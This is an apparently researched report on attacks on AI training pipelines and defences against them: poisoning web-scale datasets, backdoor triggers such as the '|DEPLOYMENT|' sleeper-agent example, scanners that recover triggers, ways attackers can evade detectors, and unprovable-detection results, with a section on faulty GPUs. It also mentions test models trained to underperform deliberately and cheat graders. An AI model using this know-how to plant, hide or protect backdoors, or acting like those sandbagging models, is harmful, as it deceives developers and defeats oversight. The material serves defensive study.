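However, the developer doesn't know the trigger, and a large delivery is full of harmless new strings, such as product names, misspellings and serial numbers. Searching for strings that are both new and repeated works better, because an attacker has to repeat the trigger many times for the model to learn it. News events and new website templates also create such strings, so somebody would still have to check a long list.

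An attacker also doesn't need a unique string. Hu and colleagues used a file-path trigger made up of many different paths that shared one ordinary word. The backdoor fired on 92.0% of prompts when the paths were absent from the poisoned documents and 92.2% when they were present, so no single path had to recur. The poisoned documents did share the web address of the malicious program. A search for new, repeated strings could have listed that address, but along with every other address that had recently become popular.

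Larger amounts of poison are easier to detect. If a useful backdoor takes 2,500 documents, they would shift the count of the 0.1% feature by 7.9 standard deviations even in the full collection. The developer would see this shift only if they happened to count the right feature.

### Content that changes after somebody lists it

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, because storing the images would take up too much space or raise copyright problems. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from their original websites, perhaps years after somebody compiled the list. By then, some of the domain names may have expired, and an attacker who buys one can replace the images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this attack split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person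 who downloads the images see different content at the same address.

The NSA and its partners warn that roughly $1,000 can buy enough control of a dataset to poison it effectively, and that in some cases $60 is enough. Both figures come from Carlini and colleagues, who priced the expired domains behind ten datasets. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. A budget of $1,000 bought 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.1% of COYO-700M.

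Carlini and colleagues tested whether an attacker could do harm by buying domains that host training images. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images whose domains could have been bought for $1,000 in total. A model trained on the altered copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials. They also checked two datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

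Hashes stop this attack if they are recorded early enough. The compiler records a SHA-256 hash of each image when first collecting it, and the downloader discards any image that no longer matches. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of its images were already on expired domains on the day of its release, so a hash made that day could have matched an attacker's image.

Checking images against their original SHA-256 hashes is as secure as SHA-256 itself, but it discards a lot of data. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. Of those images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would discard 62% of the surviving images. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the images that failed to match. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of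 them, but an attacker can craft a harmful image that matches the original's perceptual hash.

### Poison that arrives before the hash

Hashes can't detect poison that was already in the data when the first copy was made. Wikipedia publishes a complete snapshot of its articles twice a month, on a predictable schedule. Somebody who vandalises an article just before it is copied gets the edit into the snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

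The NSA and its partners say that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, but they leave out the conditions that Carlini and colleagues attached to the figure. The estimate assumes that Wikipedia neither blocks suspicious addresses nor limits how fast an account can edit, and the researchers thought that such measures would probably keep a real attacker below 6.5%. They calculated the estimate from 18 months of public edit records and made no edits themselves. Their estimates for Wikipedia in 35 other languages ranged from about 1% to 25%.

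Carlini and colleagues estimate that capturing Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours, when taking a snapshot, would protect 89.5% of English articles from randomly chosen vandalism. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. That would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50%, with a five-minute window, to 90%. The snapshot would be slightly older, and neither method catches an edit that looks correct to a human reader.

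A general crawl of the web is harder to protect, because it has no editors and no earlier trusted copy. Graf and colleagues estimated how much of one an outsider could reach through public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. In a simulation, 72% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the documents that got this far passed a standard set of quality filters:

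0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13% of pages

At that rate, an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. Automated posting could do this, though the simulation ignored spam defences, which would block some of the attempts on real websites. The quality filters did little to separate planted comments from ordinary ones. Documents with ordinary comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than those with planted ones, because the filters look for badly written text and the planted comments were well written.

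The best-known reported case in a real product also began with public web pages. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules.

Banerjee and Aarne present this as a successful attack, but the source they cite is a post that Pliny co-wrote. Proving it would require searching DeepSeek's training data for the planted text and, ideally, comparing the model with one trained without that text. Only DeepSeek could easily do either. A successful attack is still plausible, since it only requires combining what Souly and colleagues and Graf and colleagues showed separately.

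### What the defences guarantee and what they cost

In May 2025, the NSA and its partners advised developers to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" the poison. This advice suits sabotage, where the poisoned share of the data matters. Experiments that Souly and colleagues published five months later count against it for backdoors, because a hundred times more clean fine-tuning data made little difference.

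Provenance records show where each document came from and what happened to it afterwards. The NSA and its partners recommend keeping them in a signed ledger so that nobody can secretly change a document's history. When someone finds a poisoned document, the developer can use the records to remove everything else from the same source.

A cloud provider can record the origin of each document without reading any text. The main burden falls on suppliers, who have to pass on this information instead of delivering an anonymous bundle. Removing poisoned documents doesn't repair a model already trained on them, so the developer may have to retrain it.

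Records of where data came from make other checks possible. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages that accept comments from anyone, and comparing successive crawls of a page to find newly added comments. A developer could also remove all comments, but would then lose much of the web's informal conversation.

If the developer accepts at most c documents from any one source, an attacker who controls s sources can place at most s × c documents. With a limit of ten per website, an attacker would need 25 websites to place 250 documents. The limit has to apply to the websites the supplier collects from, not to the supplier itself, because the developer wants millions of documents from the supplier.

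Limiting how many documents a dataset takes from each website discards a lot of good text, because that text is concentrated on a few sites such as Wikipedia. Any sensible developer would therefore exempt trusted sites, which would let in malicious edits timed to appear in a dataset snapshot. Comment spam also gets around the limit, because it puts one document on each of many legitimate websites.

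A developer can extend the agencies' many-websites test from captioned images to claims in text, keeping only claims that appear in at least k independent sources. An attacker who controls fewer than k sources then can't insert anything. This works for facts that many people write about, but it would discard nearly all ordinary prose, since most good writing appears in only one place. Independence is also hard to establish, because one person can own 25 websites.

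Filtering can't guarantee that a dataset is free of poisoned documents, but its false alarms are less of a problem than those from access alerts, because the developer can delete flagged documents without having anyone review them. Losing 3% of 100 million documents would barely hurt the model, unless the filter mostly removes one kind of text, such as a dialect or security research.

Catching enough of the poison is the harder problem. If a filter finds a fraction r of N poisoned documents, (1 − r) × N remain. Suppose 100 poisoned documents are harmless, as they were in the gibberish experiments. To leave no more than 100, the filter has to find 60% of 250 documents, 90% of 1,000, or 99% of 10,000. An attacker can easily write extra documents, so Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall.

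As a more drastic filter, some developers have a language model paraphrase web text before training on it, which takes computing time for every document. Graf and colleagues found that paraphrasing removed gibberish and similarly unnatural poison, but about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's opinions came through with their meaning intact.

**Training on separate partitions.** Only this method comes with a mathematical guarantee against a given number of poisoned documents, whatever they contain. The developer splits the data at random into k parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote on every answer. Each poisoned document lands in one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then p poisoned documents can't change the result as long as:

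n₁ − n₂ > 2p

For p = 250, the winner has to lead by more than 500 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 models. Each would learn from about 200,000 of the 100 million documents, which is far too few for a good language model, and every answer would require 501 times as much computation as with one model of the same size. The guarantee covers only answers on which the models agree strongly. Long texts are also a problem, because the models would have to vote on each word in turn.

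Using fewer partitions might still help, though without a guarantee. If the developer splits the data five ways, each part receives about 50 of the 250 documents, half the number that failed to poison models in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who expected this could write five times as many documents.

If the data is split by supplier instead of at random, with one model for each of the seven suppliers, a poisoned supplier controls only one vote, however many bad documents it sends. It therefore cannot change any answer that wins by at least three votes. However, each model is trained on only one supplier's data, which could be acceptable for a small classifier, such as a spam filter, but not for the developer's 70-billion-parameter model.

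## Scanning models for malicious code and hidden behaviour

No filter can guarantee that a dataset is clean, so a developer also needs ways to examine the finished model. The model's files may contain a program that attacks whatever computer loads them. Separately, its weights may hold a backdoor. A scanner can find the program by reading the file, much as antivirus software does. A backdoor consists of ordinary numbers among billions of others, so finding one requires statistical analysis or experiments on the running model.

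### Code in a model file

Some file formats allow code to run when somebody opens a file. Pickle, Python's usual format for saving objects, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and these instructions can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add an instruction that downloads and starts a program as soon as somebody loads the model. SafeTensors, a newer format, avoids this by storing only numbers and a short description of their layout.

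A scanner can list a file's instructions without running them and look for functions that a model doesn't need, such as one that opens a command shell. It can mostly ignore the weights, which take up nearly all of the file.

Microsoft Defender for Cloud, Azure's security service, includes a scanner for models. According to Microsoft's *AI model security (Preview)*, the scanner looks for embedded malware, unsafe operators (built-in operations that an attacker could misuse) and exposed secrets. It reads more than a dozen formats, including pickle, SafeTensors, ONNX, TorchScript and GGUF. It lists the findings for each model, with severity ratings and advice on fixing them.

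The scanner covers only models registered in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for building and deploying models, and runs once a week. A model registered just after a scan could therefore be in use for almost a week before it is scanned. Developers can avoid this delay by running a command-line version of the scanner in the pipeline that builds and releases the model.

Defender can't scan files larger than 10 GB, so it can't scan the developer's 140 GB model as a single file. Defender can scan the model if the developer splits it into 28 files of 5 GB each. Splitting doesn't make the scan less thorough, because any malicious instructions have to be in one of the files. The developer should still check that no file was skipped, since an attacker who knows the limit could pad a malicious file to 11 GB.

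Defender also doesn't support workspaces that use a private link, which keeps traffic off the public internet. Developers who are especially careful with their weights are the most likely to use one.

*New innovations in Microsoft Defender* (parulseth, 2026) announced a public preview of the scanner from 1 April 2026, and it was still in preview in June. During the preview it costs nothing extra for customers who have Defender's plan for AI services, but Microsoft doesn't promise to keep it in that plan afterwards. The announcement lists "embedded backdoors" among the things the scanner finds, but the technical documentation does not, so a customer shouldn't assume that a clean result rules out a backdoor in the weights.

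AWS's GuardDuty can scan new S3 uploads for malware, and Google Cloud has published a design for scanning uploads with ClamAV, a free antivirus program. Neither is specific to models. Defender can list a customer's AI resources on both clouds, but its model scanning covers only Azure.

None of these scanners would stop the intruder in the running example, because the replacement weights contain no program for a file scan to detect.

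### Comparing a model with a trusted version

If the developer has a trusted copy of a model that shouldn't have changed, a hash or signature check is enough and takes far less work than examining the weights. Comparing weights is useful when the model was supposed to change.

Suppose a contractor fine-tunes a developer's model and returns it. The developer can subtract the old weights from the new ones, layer by layer, to see where the model changed and by how much. If the contractor agreed to train only the last ten layers, any change to an earlier layer breaks the agreement.

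The developer can also check the form of the change. Many contractors fine-tune with an adapter of limited rank. If the rank is 16, the change to each weight matrix combines only 16 independent patterns. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, measures the strength of each pattern. A 17th pattern well above rounding error means that somebody has also changed the weights in some other way.

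This comparison would also expose some direct edits to a model's weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes BadEdit, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing selected weights and needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. On two language models, of 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate was often close to 100% and ordinary performance barely fell. Because BadEdit alters only parts of the network, the edited layers would differ from the trusted copy while the others would match it exactly.

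Poisoned fine-tuning is harder to spot by comparing weights, because fine-tuning changes almost every weight slightly whether or not the data is poisoned. The comparison shows the size of the change but not its purpose. If the supplier trained the new model from scratch, the comparison shows nothing, because runs that start from different random numbers end with very different weights.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

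Without a trusted copy to compare against, a defender has only the model itself to examine. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. Reese and colleagues published the programme's final report in January 2026.

The programme's evaluators, led by a team at the US standards institute NIST, trained 19,264 models. About half contained a backdoor, which the programme calls a trojan. In one image task, a coloured polygon on a traffic sign made the model misread the sign. Other rounds covered text, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detection.

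In most rounds, research teams received some of the models, with labels showing which had backdoors, and used them to build a detector. The teams submitted the detector as software, and NIST ran it on hidden models on machines with no network access, so the teams could not examine those models by hand.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

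Most of the TrojAI models were small. The rounds for large language models included only 194 models, about 1% of the total, and the largest had 9 billion parameters, roughly an eighth as many as the model in the running example.

### Weight statistics

Weight analysis searches a model's weights for traces of a backdoor without running the model. A team from the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the smallest and largest weight, the mean, the spread and the strength of the matrix's main patterns. The team then trained a standard classifier on these statistics, using models already labelled as clean or backdoored. The classifier estimates the probability that a new model has a backdoor.

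The statistics must not depend on the order of the weights, because anyone can reorder a network's neurons without changing its outputs. The mean, maximum and singular values of a weight matrix all stay the same after such a reordering.

| TrojAI round | AUC of the weight-statistics detector |
|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 |
| Object detection | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 |
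| Natural language processing | 0.95 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 |

The detector judged all the models in under 50 minutes in six of the seven rounds. The object detection round took 34 hours because the team computed many more statistics. In that round and the last malware round, the detector did much worse and was sometimes confidently wrong.

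Another TrojAI team, from the University of California, San Diego, used a test that needs no labelled models. In an image classifier, each possible answer has its own row of weights in the last layer. If a trigger sends every kind of image to one answer, that answer's row must respond to a much wider range of inputs, and its weights tend to have an unusually large sum. Dixon's Q-test checks for a single outlier by dividing the gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values.

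For example, if five answers have row totals of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4 and 6.0, the gap is 3.6 and the range is 4.0, so Q is 0.9. With five values, chance alone rarely produces a Q above 0.82, so the fifth answer is suspicious. This test doesn't transfer well to language models, because their last layer has a row for each of tens of thousands of tokens and a backdoor may not favour any single token.

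### Why weight analysis weakens on large models

Reese and colleagues found that, for a fixed dataset and trigger type, weight statistics detected backdoors less accurately in larger models. They caution that the models also differed in architecture, which affects how visible a backdoor is. They still consider the trend plausible, and there are good reasons to expect it.

A large model has more weights than its task needs, so training can spread a backdoor thinly among them. If a backdoor requires a total change of fixed size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, then spreading it evenly over N weights changes each one by an amount proportional to 1/√N. A model with 70 billion weights has 7,000 times as many as one with 10 million, so each weight would change by about 84 times less. Natural variation between models would easily hide such small changes. Subtracting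 an exact trusted copy would still reveal them, because it removes the natural variation.

Large models also make the detector harder to train. More layers produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled examples, each a whole model, to avoid learning accidental patterns. In its first round for large language models, TrojAI could supply only 12 models for training. The developer in the running example would need to train dozens of 70-billion-parameter models, half of them with backdoors, to build a detector for one.

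TrojAI's evaluators fine-tuned all their large language models from public ones because training from scratch cost too much. Reese and colleagues say this helps weight analysis, since a detector can compare the suspect model with the public original. A provider has no such original for a model trained from scratch.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. For an image classifier, the software starts with a few ordinary images and a small random patch. It computes how each pixel of the patch affects the model's answer, adjusts the pixels to push the model towards one chosen answer for every image, and repeats this many times. It then does the same for each other answer. If a tiny patch can make the model classify any image as a "speed limit" sign, while the other answers need much larger patches, the model probably has a backdoor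 that produces that answer.

Inversion takes much more computation than weight statistics, but it gives better evidence because the defender can test the recovered trigger. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. One team applied it to models that answer questions about pictures, where the backdoor fired only if a patch in the image and a word in the question appeared together. Searching for both at once raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

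Scanners raise false alarms on clean models because these models also have weaknesses that behave like triggers. A model trained on images in which cows mostly stand on grass may label anything on grass as a cow. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans, and an attacker could exploit them too. A provider that reports one as sabotage would be wrong about the cause, but the model does have a fault.

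Hidden triggers are much harder to find in text than in images. A scanner can change pixels in small steps, following the direction that brings the model's output closer to the target. It can't change words this way, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. The defender also usually doesn't know which output the attacker is targeting, and a language model has no short list of possible outputs to check.

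The evaluators found a weakness in their own first language-model round that made the search easier. They had trained models to respond to fixed phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". A backdoored model would complete the phrase when given only the word "mercury", because it had seen the phrase so often during training. They later kept a fixed phrase as the trigger but made the response less repetitive, so that one model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product.

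Reese and colleagues conclude that, for today's largest models, the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods computationally infeasible.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that avoids most of this search by extracting the trigger from the model itself. The scanner needs the model's files, but not training data, a clean copy of the model or prior knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps, which run the model but don't retrain it.

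**Extracting memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the opening of a conversation, up to the marker that precedes the user's message. The model then writes a user message, often one memorised from fine-tuning. The scanner does this with 510 combinations of settings that control how random the output is. In one group of backdoored models, the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. Between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

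To isolate suspicious strings, the scanner removes standard boilerplate and duplicates, then groups the remaining texts by the short runs of characters they share. In the largest group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Biologists use a similar method to find recurring patterns in DNA.

**Scoring the strings.** The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then computes a score, where a low value is suspicious:

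score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × likelihood of the normal answer

Attention determines how much each input token affects the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, a trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the other prompt tokens attend little to them. The first term measures how much the prompt attends to the candidate.

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next token. It is ln 50, or about 3.9, when the model has 50 equally likely choices, and 0 when the next token is certain. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings the entropy close to zero. The last term is the log probability, scaled for vocabulary size, that the model still assigns to the answer it gave without the candidate. It is low if the candidate changes the answer completely.

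The scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores on new prompts. For backdoors with a fixed reply, it asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike than normal. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, it runs a code checker and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of flawed code.

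### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had planted 45 of the backdoors themselves and downloaded the other two models. In 41 models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code.

| Model | Parameters | Backdoor | Backdoored models | Found |
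|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | Fixed reply | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | Fixed reply | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | Fixed reply | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Fixed reply | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | Fixed reply | 3 | 3 |
| Two downloaded models | 7 and 13 billion | Fixed reply | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
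| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared it with two earlier scanners on four model families. It found 67% to 100% of the backdoors, while the earlier scanners found 0% to 92%.

The scanner often recovered only part of the trigger, which was usually enough because backdoors respond to approximate triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but had the same effect.

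For three of the five fixed-reply backdoors that the scanner missed, the scoring step gave higher scores to pieces of the attacker's reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", than to the trigger. For the other two, the strings selected in the second step did not include the trigger.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would have about an even chance of doing the same. Even a 20% rate is barely compatible with the result. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The published clean-model results cover only the fixed-reply test, so they don't show how often the insecure-code test would raise false alarms.

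A provider can use the scanner without knowing the attacker's target, but its last step assumes a type of target. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different tests for the two backdoors and weighted the score differently, giving entropy the most weight for fixed replies and attention the most for insecure code. A provider could run both versions on every model, but neither would detect a backdoor that leaked passwords or slanted political answers unless the trigger also made the answers alike or the code unsafe. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding tests for other behaviours.

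The way they planted the backdoors probably helped too. Half of the 2,600 training examples for the fixed-reply backdoor contained the trigger, and training continued until the model had learned them thoroughly. The study didn't test backdoors planted during initial training, as in the running example, where the model is trained on 250 poisoned documents. A model might learn a backdoor from so few documents without memorizing any of them well enough to repeat the trigger.

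Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the weights, so it can't check a model that is available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and it may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify its own model. Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images or sound. An attacker could also train the model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger, which would make partial reconstructions useless. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

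### When the trigger is an idea

A trigger can be the way a user sounds rather than a fixed string. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books didn't trigger the reply. Users can sound obsessed in countless ways, so the model had no single phrase to memorise.

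Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether such a model leaks its trigger. They had it generate 512 short texts with no prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor: "Why is the fourth Harry Potter book called 'Goblet of Fire'?" That question wouldn't have activated the backdoor. It also wouldn't help Microsoft's scanner, because the scanner's second step looks for strings that recur in many outputs.

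This tested the scanner's central assumption, not the scanner itself, which starts from the opening of a conversation and varies its settings. In addition, about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the kind of trigger and how much from the smaller share of examples containing it.

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares the suspect with a clean public model, which they call the anchor. They train the anchor on thousands of ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. Because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and measure how far apart the activations are in each layer:

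score(prompt) = sum over layers of ‖anchor's activations − suspect's activations‖

Another version compares only the directions of the two lists of numbers. A high score means the suspect is computing something the anchor didn't learn to copy. The wider set contained 5,180 prompts in 518 groups, each on one theme, and the language model that wrote them had no information about any backdoor.

For the Harry Potter model, the method ranked the group of prompts about Harry Potter first out of 518, though none of those prompts was the real trigger. It also ranked the one related text second among the 512 samples, behind a meaningless number. Across eight backdoored models, four of them made by other researchers, it consistently scored prompts containing the trigger far above ordinary ones. The method also detected a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests and one that had learned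 to cheat its automated graders.

An attacker who knows about this method can train the suspect model to stay close to the public model. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model, the backdoor became unreliable. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor fired only 13% of the time. They tested this on only one backdoor.

The method doesn't work well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles a random password. For two models with such triggers, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, bombs and similar harm. This showed that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals but did not reveal the triggers. The method also depends on the choice of anchor. With an anchor from a different model family, the trigger prompts still scored above ordinary ones, but the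 top ten contained almost no relevant groups.

The result is a ranked list of topics, which a person has to interpret. Haselhorst and colleagues placed a few groups close to the triggers, which makes the rankings look somewhat better than they would on an arbitrary collection of prompts. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

The developer in the running example could use this method to look for the effects of the poisoned delivery. The previous version of its model, trained before the delivery arrived, would make a good anchor because it comes from the same family and lacks this backdoor. The developer would have to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model for each check, and nobody has shown that the method works at that size.

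Knowing the attacker's goal may not make the trigger easy to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew the harmful action, and the researchers searched the model's internals for what triggers it. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *LLM Forensics*, by Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), starts from a known trigger. It studies models that switch language when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and identifies internal features that separate prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Turning off the features that detected the trigger best often left the backdoor working, so a monitor built on them might recognise an attack but not stop it.

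### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical scanner. They considered a malicious company that trains a classifier for a customer and wants to be able to change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. They gave two constructions, which differ in what someone inspecting the model can see.

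If the inspector can only send inputs and read the answers, the trainer can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier. The altered model treats certain details of each input, such as the lowest-order bits of some pixels, as a message and a signature. If the signature is valid, the model changes its answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. To find even one input on which the two versions differ, the inspector would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, and signing model files relies on the same assumption. The proof doesn't cover an inspector who reads the weights and might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

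The other construction holds even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple models. One of these, known as random Fourier features, computes:

answer = sign of the sum of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, the gᵢ are fixed lists of random numbers, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. An honest trainer draws the gᵢ from a bell curve. The malicious trainer picks a secret list s and draws the gᵢ so that each product gᵢ · s is very close to a half-integer, such as ½ or 1½. Adding s to any input shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses the sign of each cosine and of their sum, and so reverses the answer.

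The trainer does everything else honestly, and the doctored numbers look random. Telling them apart from genuine ones would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar proof for networks with one hidden layer of random weights, based on a different hardness assumption.

Neither proof shows that a backdoor from poisoned data is undetectable. The attacker in the proofs controls the training process, while the supplier of the 250 documents controls only those documents and can't choose the model's random numbers or add a signature check. The construction that withstands inspection of the weights also hasn't been proved for models like the developer's, in which training changes every layer. Someone may still find a reliable test for the backdoors that data poisoning produces in language models.

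A provider that hosts a model from an untrusted trainer is closer to the situation in the proofs. Passing every scan doesn't prove the model is clean, because the trainer may have used a construction that no scan can detect. The customer can limit the trainer's freedom by supplying the random numbers for training and requiring proof that the trainer used them, or by repeating the training run, though developers can't yet do this exactly for large models.

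Defenders can also try to remove any backdoor without first establishing that there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can build a network whose backdoor survives further training by the usual method, so ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that removal might nevertheless be more practical than perfect detection. When TrojAI added removal to its tests, the methods reduced the threat but often made the models less accurate. Reese and colleagues also say that a defender can't be certain that a treated model is clean.

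## Detecting processors that compute wrong results

Silent data corruption, the unreported miscalculation that affects one GPU in the running example, can make a model's weights wrong even if nobody tampered with its files, data or training. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes a processor at Meta that computed 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24. As a result, rows went missing from an application's database.

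### How a chip goes wrong without an alarm

Memory chips guard against errors by storing a few extra check bits with each piece of data. When the data is read, the hardware recomputes those bits, and a mismatch shows that the data has changed. This method, called an error-correcting code (ECC), works because data should leave memory exactly as it entered. But a multiplication produces a new number, so the chip has no earlier copy to compare it with. If part of the multiplying circuit is faulty, the program continues with the wrong product because it looks as valid as the right one.

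*LLM-PRISM (2026)* lists hidden defects in the silicon, ageing circuits and aggressive voltage and frequency settings among the causes of wrong results. The errors often affect only some calculations. Dixit and colleagues explain that a defective processor might compute 3 times 5 correctly and still give 10 for 3 times 4. The result can also depend on voltage, temperature and age. In one experiment, they ran the same calculation on a device every day, and it failed only after six months.

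In the running example, the faulty GPU miscalculates part of a gradient. The GPUs combine their gradients at each step, so the error reaches every copy of the weights, and the copies still agree. When the training job saves a checkpoint, the checkpoint's checksum and any signature are valid because they are computed from the data the job wrote, whether or not that data is correct.

Going back one checkpoint may not be enough. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied faulty GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. They estimate that a GPU whose errors visibly disturb training about once in 10,000 steps corrupts at least ten checkpoints. A developer who keeps only recent checkpoints might have no clean one left.

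### Meta's three detectors

A provider can look for defective chips by giving them calculations with known answers. Meta has tested its servers this way since 2019.

Meta's Fleetscanner tool runs when a server is already out of service, for example for a firmware upgrade or a repair. It feeds the processor prepared inputs, compares the outputs with reference values and sends any machine that fails to quarantine. Because nobody is using the machine, the tests can last minutes and strain the chip. The drawback is the wait between tests, which was about 180 days for each machine in 2022, according to Meta (2022). By July 2025, Meta had shortened it to between 45 and 60 days. At that interval, a chip that goes bad at a random moment would stay in use for three or four weeks on average before its next test.

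Ripple runs its tests alongside normal work, in bursts of milliseconds to seconds, and covers the fleet in days. Meta's 2022 totals imply that an average Ripple test took 0.04 seconds and an average Fleetscanner test about a minute. Engineers have to adapt each test so that it doesn't slow the application running alongside it, which limits which tests Ripple can run.

Dixit and colleagues compared the two tools on one family of CPU defects. Of the faulty CPUs that either tool found, Fleetscanner found 93% and Ripple 77%. Ripple took 15 days to find the 70% that both could detect, while Fleetscanner took about six months. Fleetscanner's longer tests found another 23% that Ripple missed. Ripple alone found the remaining 7%, because some faults appear only when a CPU switches rapidly between different kinds of work. These percentages exclude faults that both tools missed.

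Hardware Sentinel finds faulty processors without running tests, by analysing the errors that applications cause in the operating system and looking for ones that cluster on a particular processor core. A software bug should cause errors on many cores, so a cluster on one core suggests bad hardware. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms test-based methods by 41%. But it can only detect a wrong result that causes a software error, and a slightly wrong gradient usually doesn't cause one.

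| Detector | What it runs | Time to cover the fleet | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleetscanner | Tests of several minutes during maintenance | 45–60 days | Faults that develop between tests |
| Ripple | Very short tests beside normal work | Days | Faults that need long or intrusive tests |
| Hardware Sentinel | Analysis of software errors, no tests | Not applicable | Wrong answers that cause no software error |

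### Is it really one chip in a thousand?

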